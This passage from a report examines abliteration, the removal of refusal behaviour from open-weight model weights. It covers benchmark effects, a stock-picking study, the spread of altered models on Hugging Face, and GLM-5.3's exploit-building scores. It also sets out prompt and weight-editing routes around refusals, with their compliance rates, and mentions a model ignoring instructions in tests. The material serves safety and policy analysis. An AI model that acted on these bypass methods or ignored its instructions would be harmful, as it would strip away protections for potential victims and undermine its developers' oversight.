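| Llama 3 8B | Wollschläger and colleagues | 58.1 → 55.5 | 52.8 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Wollschläger and colleagues | 76.9 → 75.7 | 70.8 → 63.3 |
| Qwen 27B | Forum post | 84.4 → 83.8 | 58.3 → 51.4 |

Test settings differ between sources, so only the change within each row is meaningful. General knowledge scores fall slightly, by at most 2.6 points, in the smallest model. TruthfulQA scores fall more than that in every model. The largest 2024 models lost at most 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, and the newer Qwen models lost about twice as much.

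Some of this damage comes from the particular direction removed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of their own directions, which controlled refusal about as well, reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average and caused no MMLU loss in Llama 3 8B. But TruthfulQA scores still fell in all seven models. A more careful alteration might also have done less damage in the forum measurement, since the altered model's publisher describes the alteration as crude.

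These results do not show why TruthfulQA scores fall. The questions may be close to those the models used to refuse, or the models may have become more agreeable in general. Distinguishing these explanations requires a task with questions unlike any the models used to refuse.

### A task with nothing to refuse

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares original and abliterated models on stock picking, using a Gemma model, a Qwen model and an abliterated version of each from the same publisher. The models played the research director of a fund and bet on whether a share would rise or fall over the coming weeks. They read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, then gave a decision, a confidence level and a one-sentence argument against their own choice. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, and each model answered five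 times per company each week. This gives $60 \times 18 \times 5 \times 4 = 21{,}600$ decisions.

The original models never refused, and no version beat the market. Weekly share movements are close to random, so a consistent gap between two versions of a model probably reflects inclination more than skill.

The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this prediction in advance. Both versions of each model read identical evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, although prices mostly rose during the period. The altered Gemma model first received garbled instructions because of an outdated template, so Fafuła discarded those results and reran that part.

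A more tentative finding is that the abliterated models used fewer words of doubt in the sentence arguing against their own decision. The frequency of these words fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Fafuła had planned this comparison but finalized the word list only after the run, and reports the result as exploratory. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because none of the models expressed it often enough to measure.

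Average confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fafuła emphasizes this difference in direction, but the change in Gemma's average is tiny, though the share of its decisions with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen's time horizons also changed. The original model chose the shortest option, one week, about 95% of the time, and the altered version chose it about 55% of the time.

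General damage is an unlikely explanation. Every answer was in the required format, and repeated answers to the same question were as consistent as before. The altered Qwen model followed the detailed instructions exactly as well as the original, though Gemma's answers became a little less specific about what would change the answer.

The cause of the shift is harder to establish. The publisher has not fully disclosed its procedure, so the altered models may differ from the originals by more than one direction. The study also had no comparison model with an unrelated direction removed in the same way, so we cannot tell whether the refusal direction itself plays a role in caution or whether any edit of that size would have changed the bets. The evidence comes from two pairs of models performing one role in Polish. Fafuła notes that the optimism may be part of a wider shift towards positivity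 or agreeableness. Such a shift would fit the fall in TruthfulQA scores, but nobody has tested this connection yet.

The results don't contradict the 2024 capability tests, which would not detect a change in which way a model tends to decide when the evidence is balanced. An agent acting for someone makes many such decisions.

### How thin the layer is

People often describe refusal as a thin layer over an otherwise unchanged model. This implies both that the model underneath still has its old knowledge and judgement and that removing the layer changes nothing else.

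There is now extensive evidence that models can still recognize harmful requests after they become less likely to refuse them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Of these versions, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original models did. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with at least 97.7% accuracy in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

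At the last token of the template, where the answer begins, the same kind of classifier missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal. The separation at this position had shrunk more in versions that complied more. Zhao and colleagues had distinguished the same two positions, and the damage is at the one tied to refusal. They had also found that the harm signal remained when they fine-tuned models on harmful requests with compliant answers.

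Cao and colleagues caution that the model may not use the information a classifier finds in its activations. Their models lost refusal through fine-tuning, so the result may not fully apply to models whose refusal direction was removed. But it suggests that a model can comply with a harmful request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. In that sense the layer is thin, because losing refusal mainly weakens the link between recognising harm and declining.

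The evidence for the second idea is much weaker. Abliterated models keep nearly all their measured knowledge and score close to the originals on most benchmarks, but they do worse on questions that invite false answers, and they made different bets in the one careful test of their inclinations. Their behaviour as agents needs to be tested again, because the original models' results may not apply.

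## How modified models spread and what harm is known

The altered Gemma and Qwen models in Fafuła's stock-picking study came ready-made from a publisher that offers them for download, and thousands of similar models are in circulation. Testers have measured what some of the newest open-weight models can do, and altered copies are easy to get, but there is very little information about what people have done with the altered copies.

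### From a forum post to a subscription

After the forum post of April 2024, hobbyists coined the word "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Hobbyists were sharing "uncensored" models made in other ways before 2024, so the demand already existed.

Much of the sharing takes place on Hugging Face, a website where companies, academics and hobbyists post models for others to download. Stokel-Walker's July figure of more than 6,500 models is for this site, and many of those models were still there in November.

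The altered models now include some of the strongest open-weight ones. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but held back the newer model's weights for two weeks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the weights' release.

GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and are too large to run without data-centre hardware, so most people who download an altered copy could not run it at home. They would have to rent machines or pay someone who has already rented them.

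Around the beginning of September 2026, a start-up began selling access, for $20 a month, to open-weight models whose safeguards it has permanently removed (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The company's suggested uses include testing an organisation's defences and generating training data.

A subscription spares the customer the hardware and the technical work. It also restores some of the control that is lost when people run private copies. The seller can see what customers ask, though it doesn't necessarily monitor them. It presumably has a payment record for each customer, and it could add filters or check identities. A court or regulator could order it to do more.

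### What 6,500 tagged models amount to

The July figure combines models with three tags: "abliterated", "uncensored" and one taken from the name of a removal tool. The "uncensored" tag also covers models made by other methods, such as fine-tuning, so the total probably overstates how many models use the 2024 finding.

The figure could be higher or lower than the actual number of altered models. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so a tagged model may still refuse requests. They also often post one altered model several times in different compressed formats, and each posting can carry the tag. The figure leaves out altered models with none of the three tags, models on other sites, and models that people keep private.

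The word "abliterated" dates from 2024, so the number of models with that tag must have risen from zero in a little over two years. The July count, taken on a single date, is not enough to tell whether the rise is speeding up or levelling off, or whether it has been faster than the growth of Hugging Face as a whole.

The count also does not measure use. A tiny model that nobody has downloaded counts the same as an altered GLM-5.3, which would let a person do far more. Download figures would help a little, but they would not separate people who mean harm from researchers, automated systems and the curious. The count does show that someone who wants a model that rarely refuses can find one without knowing any linear algebra.

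### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself mean that it was designed for any of these purposes. The altered model will answer questions about malware, but it will also answer innocent questions that the original wrongly declined.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. In November the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions. The uploader says this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that advertise offensive uses, including one whose makers say they tested it on producing working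 ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

It is hard to tell from this one removal what rule the site follows, if it has a consistent one. The explicit name seems to have played a part, since the uploader's less explicitly named version stayed up. The two versions may be nearly equivalent for an attacker, because both are GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals gone. An uploader who wants to avoid removal could choose a blander name. Stokel-Walker thinks the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the question more pressing.

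Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the altered models to everyone. Downloading an altered copy saves a skilled group some money and effort, while a person with no technical skill may have no other way to get one.

The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". The developer also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting. That could be true, but tag counts cannot confirm it, and a tool's developer cannot see how people use the models afterwards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh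 the risks.

Arditi feels "a bit torn". In 何's summary, Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed. People could then customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Removing a model's refusals matters little if the model cannot do anything dangerous. The best evidence of whether models can do dangerous things concerns cyberattacks, because testers can give a model a program with a security flaw in an isolated environment and see whether the model breaks in.

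The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the government's standards agency that tests AI models, first examined Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. In cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

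One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The model must then build an exploit (a program or input that uses a flaw to make software misbehave) and make it as powerful as possible. The benchmark gives credit for 16 achievements, which range from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

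On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored only a little over half as high as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Shortly after the launch, however, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described it as a rival to both in agentic work, at roughly half the running cost.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that distance. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, though about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic published its own study twelve days later. In April, the company had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could build exploits. It had given the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders'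 head start is over, because anyone can now download a model with similar abilities.

Vonk sets out the scores from both assessments:

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known V8 flaws, 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Full hijack of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
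| CAISI | ExploitGym, another exploit-building test | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

In the first row, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of its 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference of six successes. If every attempt were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much over half the time, so the test does not show that Mythos Preview is better at this task. It also does not show that the models are equal. The benchmark tests models on 41 flaws, so 410 attempts would be ten per flaw. Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the comparison is less precise than it would be with 410 independent attempts.

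On the second test, both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic takes GLM-5.3's 4% as a sign that the model has crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for this, although the first test also supports it.

GLM-5.3 looks much weaker in CAISI's figures than in Anthropic's, partly because the two organisations count differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted complete exploits among all attempts. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its own model from April, whereas CAISI used the best score by any US model, which may well have come from a newer model. The conclusions are compatible, because a model that in August was nearly level with the strongest US model of April would be about four months behind.

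Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 directly. One had it work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits in eight hours, which would have cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show what an expert can do with the models, but they are less informative about how often such attempts succeed or how a novice would fare.

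Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative. The study ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues in favour of running models locally, notes that the concern can be both genuine and commercially convenient. CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies either, since it is part of the US government, which treats AI as a contest with China.

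Other testers reached broadly similar views of the model's capability. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code, 日本時事新聞 reported in November in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

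Open-weight models' lag behind closed models also seems to be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. If that holds, the cyber capabilities of the best closed models will be available within a year in models that people can download and strip of their refusals.

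### How much the refusals had been preventing

The capability tests do not measure how much an attacker gains by removing refusals, because that depends on what the unaltered model would have refused to do.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and tested them on GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, and still did when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so even a successful one might not have helped an attacker much.

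CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to build exploits over as many as 300 turns, and it never refused. People who test defences also routinely build exploits for known flaws, and none of the tasks included a stated harmful intention. Whether GLM-5.2 refuses therefore depends largely on how a request is presented. An attacker who asks for a working exploit without mentioning the target may not need to remove the model's refusals.

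The same assessment included sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than the US models, and in more detail. CAISI scored how fully the model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so the results measure its safeguards but don't show whether it could help someone make a weapon.

CAISI did not test any model whose refusals had been removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anthropic did run such a test. In a simulated world, its researchers asked GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system, which the model normally declines to do. They tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each. Two changed only the text the model received, and it complied in 64% and 92% of trials. The third removed the refusals from the weights, and the model complied in all 50 trials.

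The 100% figure comes from that one scenario. On a wider range of clearly harmful requests, the altered model still refused between 2% and 12%, compared with more than 90% before it was altered. These results are consistent, since a model that refuses 5% of the time could comply in 50 trials out of 50. The uploader of an altered GLM-5.3 claims a refusal rate of 7.5%, which falls in the same range, although that test may have used very different requests.

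Altering the weights therefore increased compliance, but by less than comparing the 100% compliance rate with the model's usual refusals would suggest. Someone with a good prompt and no technical skill would already have got what they wanted from the unmodified model in most trials. Removing the safeguards mainly makes compliance reliable. This may matter most for an agent that takes hundreds of steps without supervision, because a single refusal can stop the whole attack.

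Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to alter the model, and estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. A criminal business or an intelligence service could easily afford either sum. The cost would discourage some hobbyists, but they can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

The altered GLM-5.3 answered science questions as well as the original. Given Fafuła's results, though, testers would need to run the exploit benchmarks on altered models to know whether they carry out attacks as well as the originals. They might be slightly worse, for example by following a bad lead for too long.

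Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques they used on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Limited access partly explains this result. Claude refused when the researchers used the weakest of the three techniques, but outsiders cannot use the other two because Anthropic keeps the weights private and limits what customers can send. If the weights of a Claude model leaked, its refusals might be as easy to remove as GLM-5.3's.

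Anthropic also says GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, however, the unaltered model refused more than nine in ten clearly harmful requests, so it had some safeguards. The description is fair only if a meaningful safeguard must withstand deliberate attempts to remove it, and few open-weight models have safeguards that meet that standard.

### Attacks in the real world

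When GLM-5.3 launched in August, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, saw it as another step in an inevitable spread of strong hacking abilities. In October, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. These positions are consistent, because a model can be capable of an attack and easy to obtain before anyone has used it for one.

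Later coverage has not documented an attack on a real victim either. The reports on GLM-5.3 from AsiaOne in late October and 日本時事新聞 in November describe controlled tests. Stokel-Walker argued on 11 November that the dangers were not hypothetical, but the evidence was Anthropic's laboratory results.

Attackers may not be very good at using these tools yet. Axios reported in June that much of the AI-made malware in circulation was poor, and that attackers' skill lagged behind their ambitions. GLM-5.3 came later and takes less skill to use. But breaking into a browser on a test machine is only one part of a crime. The attacker also has to choose a victim, get the exploit to them, avoid detection and make money from the result.

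The absence of known attacks is only limited evidence that none have occurred. The weights had been public for only a month or two when Lambert wrote, and investigations often take longer. Private use also leaves no logs for a developer to search. Investigators who recover an exploit may be unable to tell which model helped write it, or whether any model did.

Attackers could have used GLM-5.3 in a fair number of serious attacks without any being publicly traced to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 20 such attacks and that investigators publicly trace one in 50 to a particular model. The chance that they would have traced none of the 20 is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. With 200 attacks at the same tracing rate, that chance falls to about 2%, so a complete lack of attributed attacks does count against a very large wave.

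To attribute a confirmed attack to the removal of the refusal direction, investigators would need to know that the attacker used an altered copy and that the original model would have refused. GLM-5.2 built exploits without refusing when nobody mentioned a crime, and prompts alone were often enough to get past GLM-5.3's refusals. Some attacks with open-weight models would therefore have gone ahead even if nobody had removed the models' refusals.

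Cyberattacks also leave clearer traces than other kinds of harm. An altered model might help someone write more convincing fraud, harass a former partner or plan an act of violence, and the victim would have little reason to suspect that a model was involved. The tests of GLM-5.3 did not measure how often people use altered models in these ways.

### Defensive uses and the case for hardening systems

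Abilities that help an attacker break into software also help its owner find weak points. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this about GLM-5.3, and the browser flaws they reported to a maintainer are an example. As 何 notes, Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A defender often has to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, which is harder with a model that refuses requests containing the word "attack".

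It is less clear that defenders need models with their refusals removed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations it trusted, and they found vulnerabilities on a large scale. An unaltered GLM-5.2 did exploit-building work. Altered models probably mostly help people outside such access programmes whose work involves requests that sound openly malicious, such as writing realistic ransomware to test a company's backups. These people may include small firms and researchers in poorer countries.

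Some security agencies have shifted their attention from AI models to the systems those models could be used to attack. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats, and called for action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as accepting that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. On this view, governments would do better to make systems harder to break into than to argue about who may have which models.

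Hardening works regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use. A patched browser resists an exploit whether it comes from an altered GLM-5.3, a leaked American model or a human expert. Hardening also does not depend on finding and deleting thousands of files that people have already copied.

Defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write the repairs and get them installed, which can take months or years in hospitals and factories. AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. ExploitBench measures something close to this by giving a model a published repair and asking it to work back to an exploit. Attackers can learn where to look from every security update, so anyone who is slow to install it is exposed. Even a few months' delay before attackers get a strong model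 therefore helps defenders, if they use the time to repair their systems.

Hardening software also does not prevent misuse that works without breaking into software, such as fraud that relies on persuasion. Safeguards against biological misuse, a subject on which GLM-5.2 gave information more readily than its American rivals, depend partly on laboratories and the companies that sell them materials.

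## The arguments for publishing such findings and for withholding them

Researchers who find a weakness in AI models have a reason to keep it quiet for a while if even a few months' delay helps defenders. They also have a reason to publish it, because developers and governments cannot respond to a weakness they don't know about. Arditi and colleagues twice explained their decision to publish, and conceded slightly more the second time.

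### The researchers' defence

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post of April 2024, considered whether it was good on balance to publish a new way of removing refusals from a model's weights. It concluded that publishing the method introduced no new risk, because earlier papers had shown that fine-tuning on malicious examples could cheaply undo safety training. The developers of every model in the study had also released its base model, which had no safety training to remove.

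The argument from fine-tuning is stronger than the argument from base models, because fine-tuning produces a working chat model that complies with harmful requests, which is what a misuser would want. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so most people would have to train it further before it was much use to them.

By June, Arditi and colleagues had softened the claim, acknowledging in the paper that their method "marginally lowers the bar". It was simpler than fine-tuning and could alter a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They still believed it did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. The softer claim is easier to defend, since some people put off by fine-tuning will try a cheaper and simpler method.

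The researchers' case for publishing rests on timing. They wrote that language models in 2024 probably posed little risk of serious misuse, but that models were improving fast and this could soon change. Anyone deciding whether to release the weights of a more powerful model needs to know that the refusals stored in them will not survive, and the researchers thought a scientific consensus on this was crucial for policy. On this view, withholding the finding is also dangerous, because a government might allow the release of a hazardous model in the belief that its refusals would survive. It is much better to discover that mistake with Llama 2 than with GLM-5.3.

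Nanda, who supervised the project, later reviewed the decision in a comment under the post. The team had discussed whether to publish, and Nanda had thought it was clearly fine, reasoning that anyone who wanted an unrestricted model would fine-tune one, and that with open weights a single person could do this and share the result with everyone else. Nanda now thinks demand was greater than expected. The new method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, other people wrote good software and tutorials for it, and hobbyists with little computing power used it.

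Nanda still believes that unrestricted models would have been available whether or not the paper was published. The paper probably made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards are, but Nanda doesn't know whether that changed anything. Nanda thinks its effect on research outweighs the rest, pointing to more than 400 citations, some follow-up work inside every frontier lab, and a period when newcomers to interpretability often named the paper as their reason for joining the field. Nanda supervised the paper and so is hardly a neutral judge of its effects, but does volunteer a mistake.

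### The case for open work

The wider argument for openness predates the refusal paper. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argues that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is difficult, and that secrecy makes a solution less likely if finding one takes many people combining different approaches. Publishing brings in students and academics who would never see work that circulates privately among the well connected. Researchers who expect to publish also tend to check their results more carefully, and readers catch some of the errors they miss.

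*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, gives an example of readers doing this. Two interpretability papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Resolving such a conflict requires outsiders who can see both papers.

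Other researchers refined the refusal finding after it was published. Wollschläger and colleagues found further directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from the recognition of harm. If Arditi's group had sent a private memo to a few companies instead of publishing, those companies might still believe that a single direction controls refusal, and might be basing their defences on that belief.

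Some of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected thought the answer was clearly to publish. Nanda, writing a year before the refusal project, wanted a large and thriving field, opposed secrecy, and called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. One reader argued that because very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on making models more capable, a publication that helps both groups speeds up interpretability by a much larger proportion.

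Nanda and Stephen Casper, who led the survey of open-weight risks, both suggested that the important decision comes before publication, since it is often better not to do work that is too dangerous to publish. This is sensible advice for choosing a project, but it would not have helped here. The method for removing refusals came from a fallback idea partway through the project, and the group already had the result by the time there was any reason to worry.

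### Information as a hazard

The case for withholding findings starts with information hazards, which the philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several types, including data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, knowing that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a capable group to work out how to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility, even one that has already been published.

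The attention hazard directly challenges Arditi and colleagues' defence, which depended on what people already knew. Bostrom points out that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and that publicity shortens the search. He suggests that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much potential it still has. By that measure, the refusal direction still had a lot of potential in April 2024, since hobbyists soon gave its removal a nickname and shared thousands of altered models. A specialist could have found the fine-tuning papers before then, but most of these hobbyists had evidently not been using them.

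Bostrom catalogues the harms information can cause, but deliberately leaves open how common they are and how they compare with its benefits. He does not conclude that researchers should keep more secrets. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable, and banning a book can increase its sales. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If word had leaked in 2024 that large companies wanted a paper about refusal kept quiet, the leak might have drawn more attention to the method than the paper did.

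Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to turn this kind of worry into rules with its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), after a long debate had produced very few policies that an organisation or a person could follow. The typical danger it describes is information that speeds up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The policy mostly sets out a process, and the people running a project still have to judge whether a particular idea is hazardous.

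An internal policy has the advantage of being in place before anyone has an exciting result to announce, but it covers only the people who work under it. The refusal paper had authors from ETH Zürich, the University of Maryland, MIT and Anthropic, and Arditi was independent, so no single employer's policy would have settled whether to publish. Much safety research is done by loose groups like this one, often in mentoring programmes.

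### Hobbhahn and Chan's recommendation

Hobbhahn and Chan's post begins with the case for publishing interpretability results, but they wrote it because several people had objected to publishing them. The main worry was that understanding a model makes it easier to improve. A result might contain a useful trick, inspire somebody else to find one, or speed up engineers' trial and error.

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan could find little evidence that interpretability research had made models more capable. Two papers on improving capabilities had taken their core motivation from Anthropic's study of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, but there were few other gains. Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring, because they expected interpretability to become useful for safety and for capabilities at roughly the same rate. The record may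 also look different if interpretability is defined more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford post that counts informal analysis as interpretability, credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements to models.

There are also smaller concerns about publishing. If researchers publish a test for deception, a developer might train models that pass it but still deceive in ways it misses. Nobody can take back a publication once others have copied it. A few findings probably account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned very little about whether a major one would be safe.

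Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that there is no general answer and that the decision should depend on how much a piece of work advances alignment compared with capabilities. They recommend showing work with high potential for capabilities only to a few trusted people and organisations at first, and publishing the rest widely. Between those extremes, they describe steps towards a wider audience, from a private document to a specialist forum, a public preprint and finally a conference. Foundational insights need the most caution, methods that detect something inside a model need less, and another example of a known phenomenon needs very little.

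The refusal finding would easily have passed Hobbhahn and Chan's test, because it made no model more capable and was one more example of a concept that a model represents as a direction. Any harm it did came from weakening a safeguard, which they hardly discuss. That is a fair omission in a post about capabilities, but a researcher who used their criteria as a general safety check would have missed the problem. Arditi's group did release the finding in stages, first on the forum, then as a preprint and then at a conference. This gave little protection because, as Hobbhahn and Chan had warned, a forum post can reach a very wide audience if it catches on.

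Some contributors wanted much more restraint. Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, would create a large interpretability community that shared research freely among its members but with no one else, if given "magic coordination powers". This would be hard without such powers, because the community would have to keep its secrets while recruiting widely, and its members would have to give up the publications on which academic careers depend. If the group stayed small enough to be trustworthy, it might be too small to solve the problem.

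### Whether anyone can patch the flaw

Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) advise AI researchers not to adopt this practice without checking that the same conditions hold in their field.

Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so publication helps them less than it seems to.

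Flaws in locks can be hard to fix after they are published. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same system. The researcher knew of no simple, fully effective fix except giving up master keys, and building owners would have had to replace their locks one by one. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but the researcher came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal.

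Shevlane and Dafoe compare much of AI misuse to flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software, because it exploits social habits more than faulty code. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

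They were not writing about flaws in a model's own weights, so their argument needs some adjustment here. Browser users install security updates because they are the likely victims of an attack, and a building owner can choose to pay for new locks. But a person who runs an altered model has no reason to want its refusals repaired, because that is the person the safeguard was meant to stop. Even if Meta had written a perfect repair for Llama 3 in 2024 and offered it to every owner of a copy, the people it was meant to stop would not have installed it.

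Developers could in principle patch the weakness, but slowly, because they release new models every few months and can train each one differently. Old models also matter less as better ones appear. Llama 2 is no safer than it was in 2023, but a criminal who wants help attacking a browser in late 2026 has little use for it. A repair that worked only on future models would cover most of the models worth worrying about after a year or two.

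A working repair would have to exist, and every developer of a strong open-weight model would have to adopt it, because a misuser can pick whichever model lacks it. So far this has not happened. Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, found in December that models from four open-weight families still lost nearly all their refusals. Researchers have proposed defences, including one from Carnegie Mellon that Voss (2026) describes in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*.

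Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". How wide this zone is depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts, code helps people who could not have written it, and finished weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. The refusal method spread in a similar sequence, from a paper with code to tutorials and then to altered models that anyone could download. Arditi's group released only the paper and code, but the tutorials and altered models depended on that release.

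Shevlane and Dafoe directly oppose the April post's later argument on one point. Researchers often reason that a publication adds little because similar work has already been published, or because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore both considerations and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise researchers could publish a hundred papers that each make misuse slightly easier, and justify each one by saying it adds little.

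This argument is persuasive as a rule for a field, but it is harder to apply to a single decision made after related work has been published. In April 2024 the fine-tuning papers were already public, and Arditi's group could not have changed that by withholding its own finding. The group was right to take those papers into account when judging the effect of its own publication, but if it also wanted to set an example for the next finding, it should have considered the broader question for the field as well.

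### What staged disclosure could have meant in April 2024

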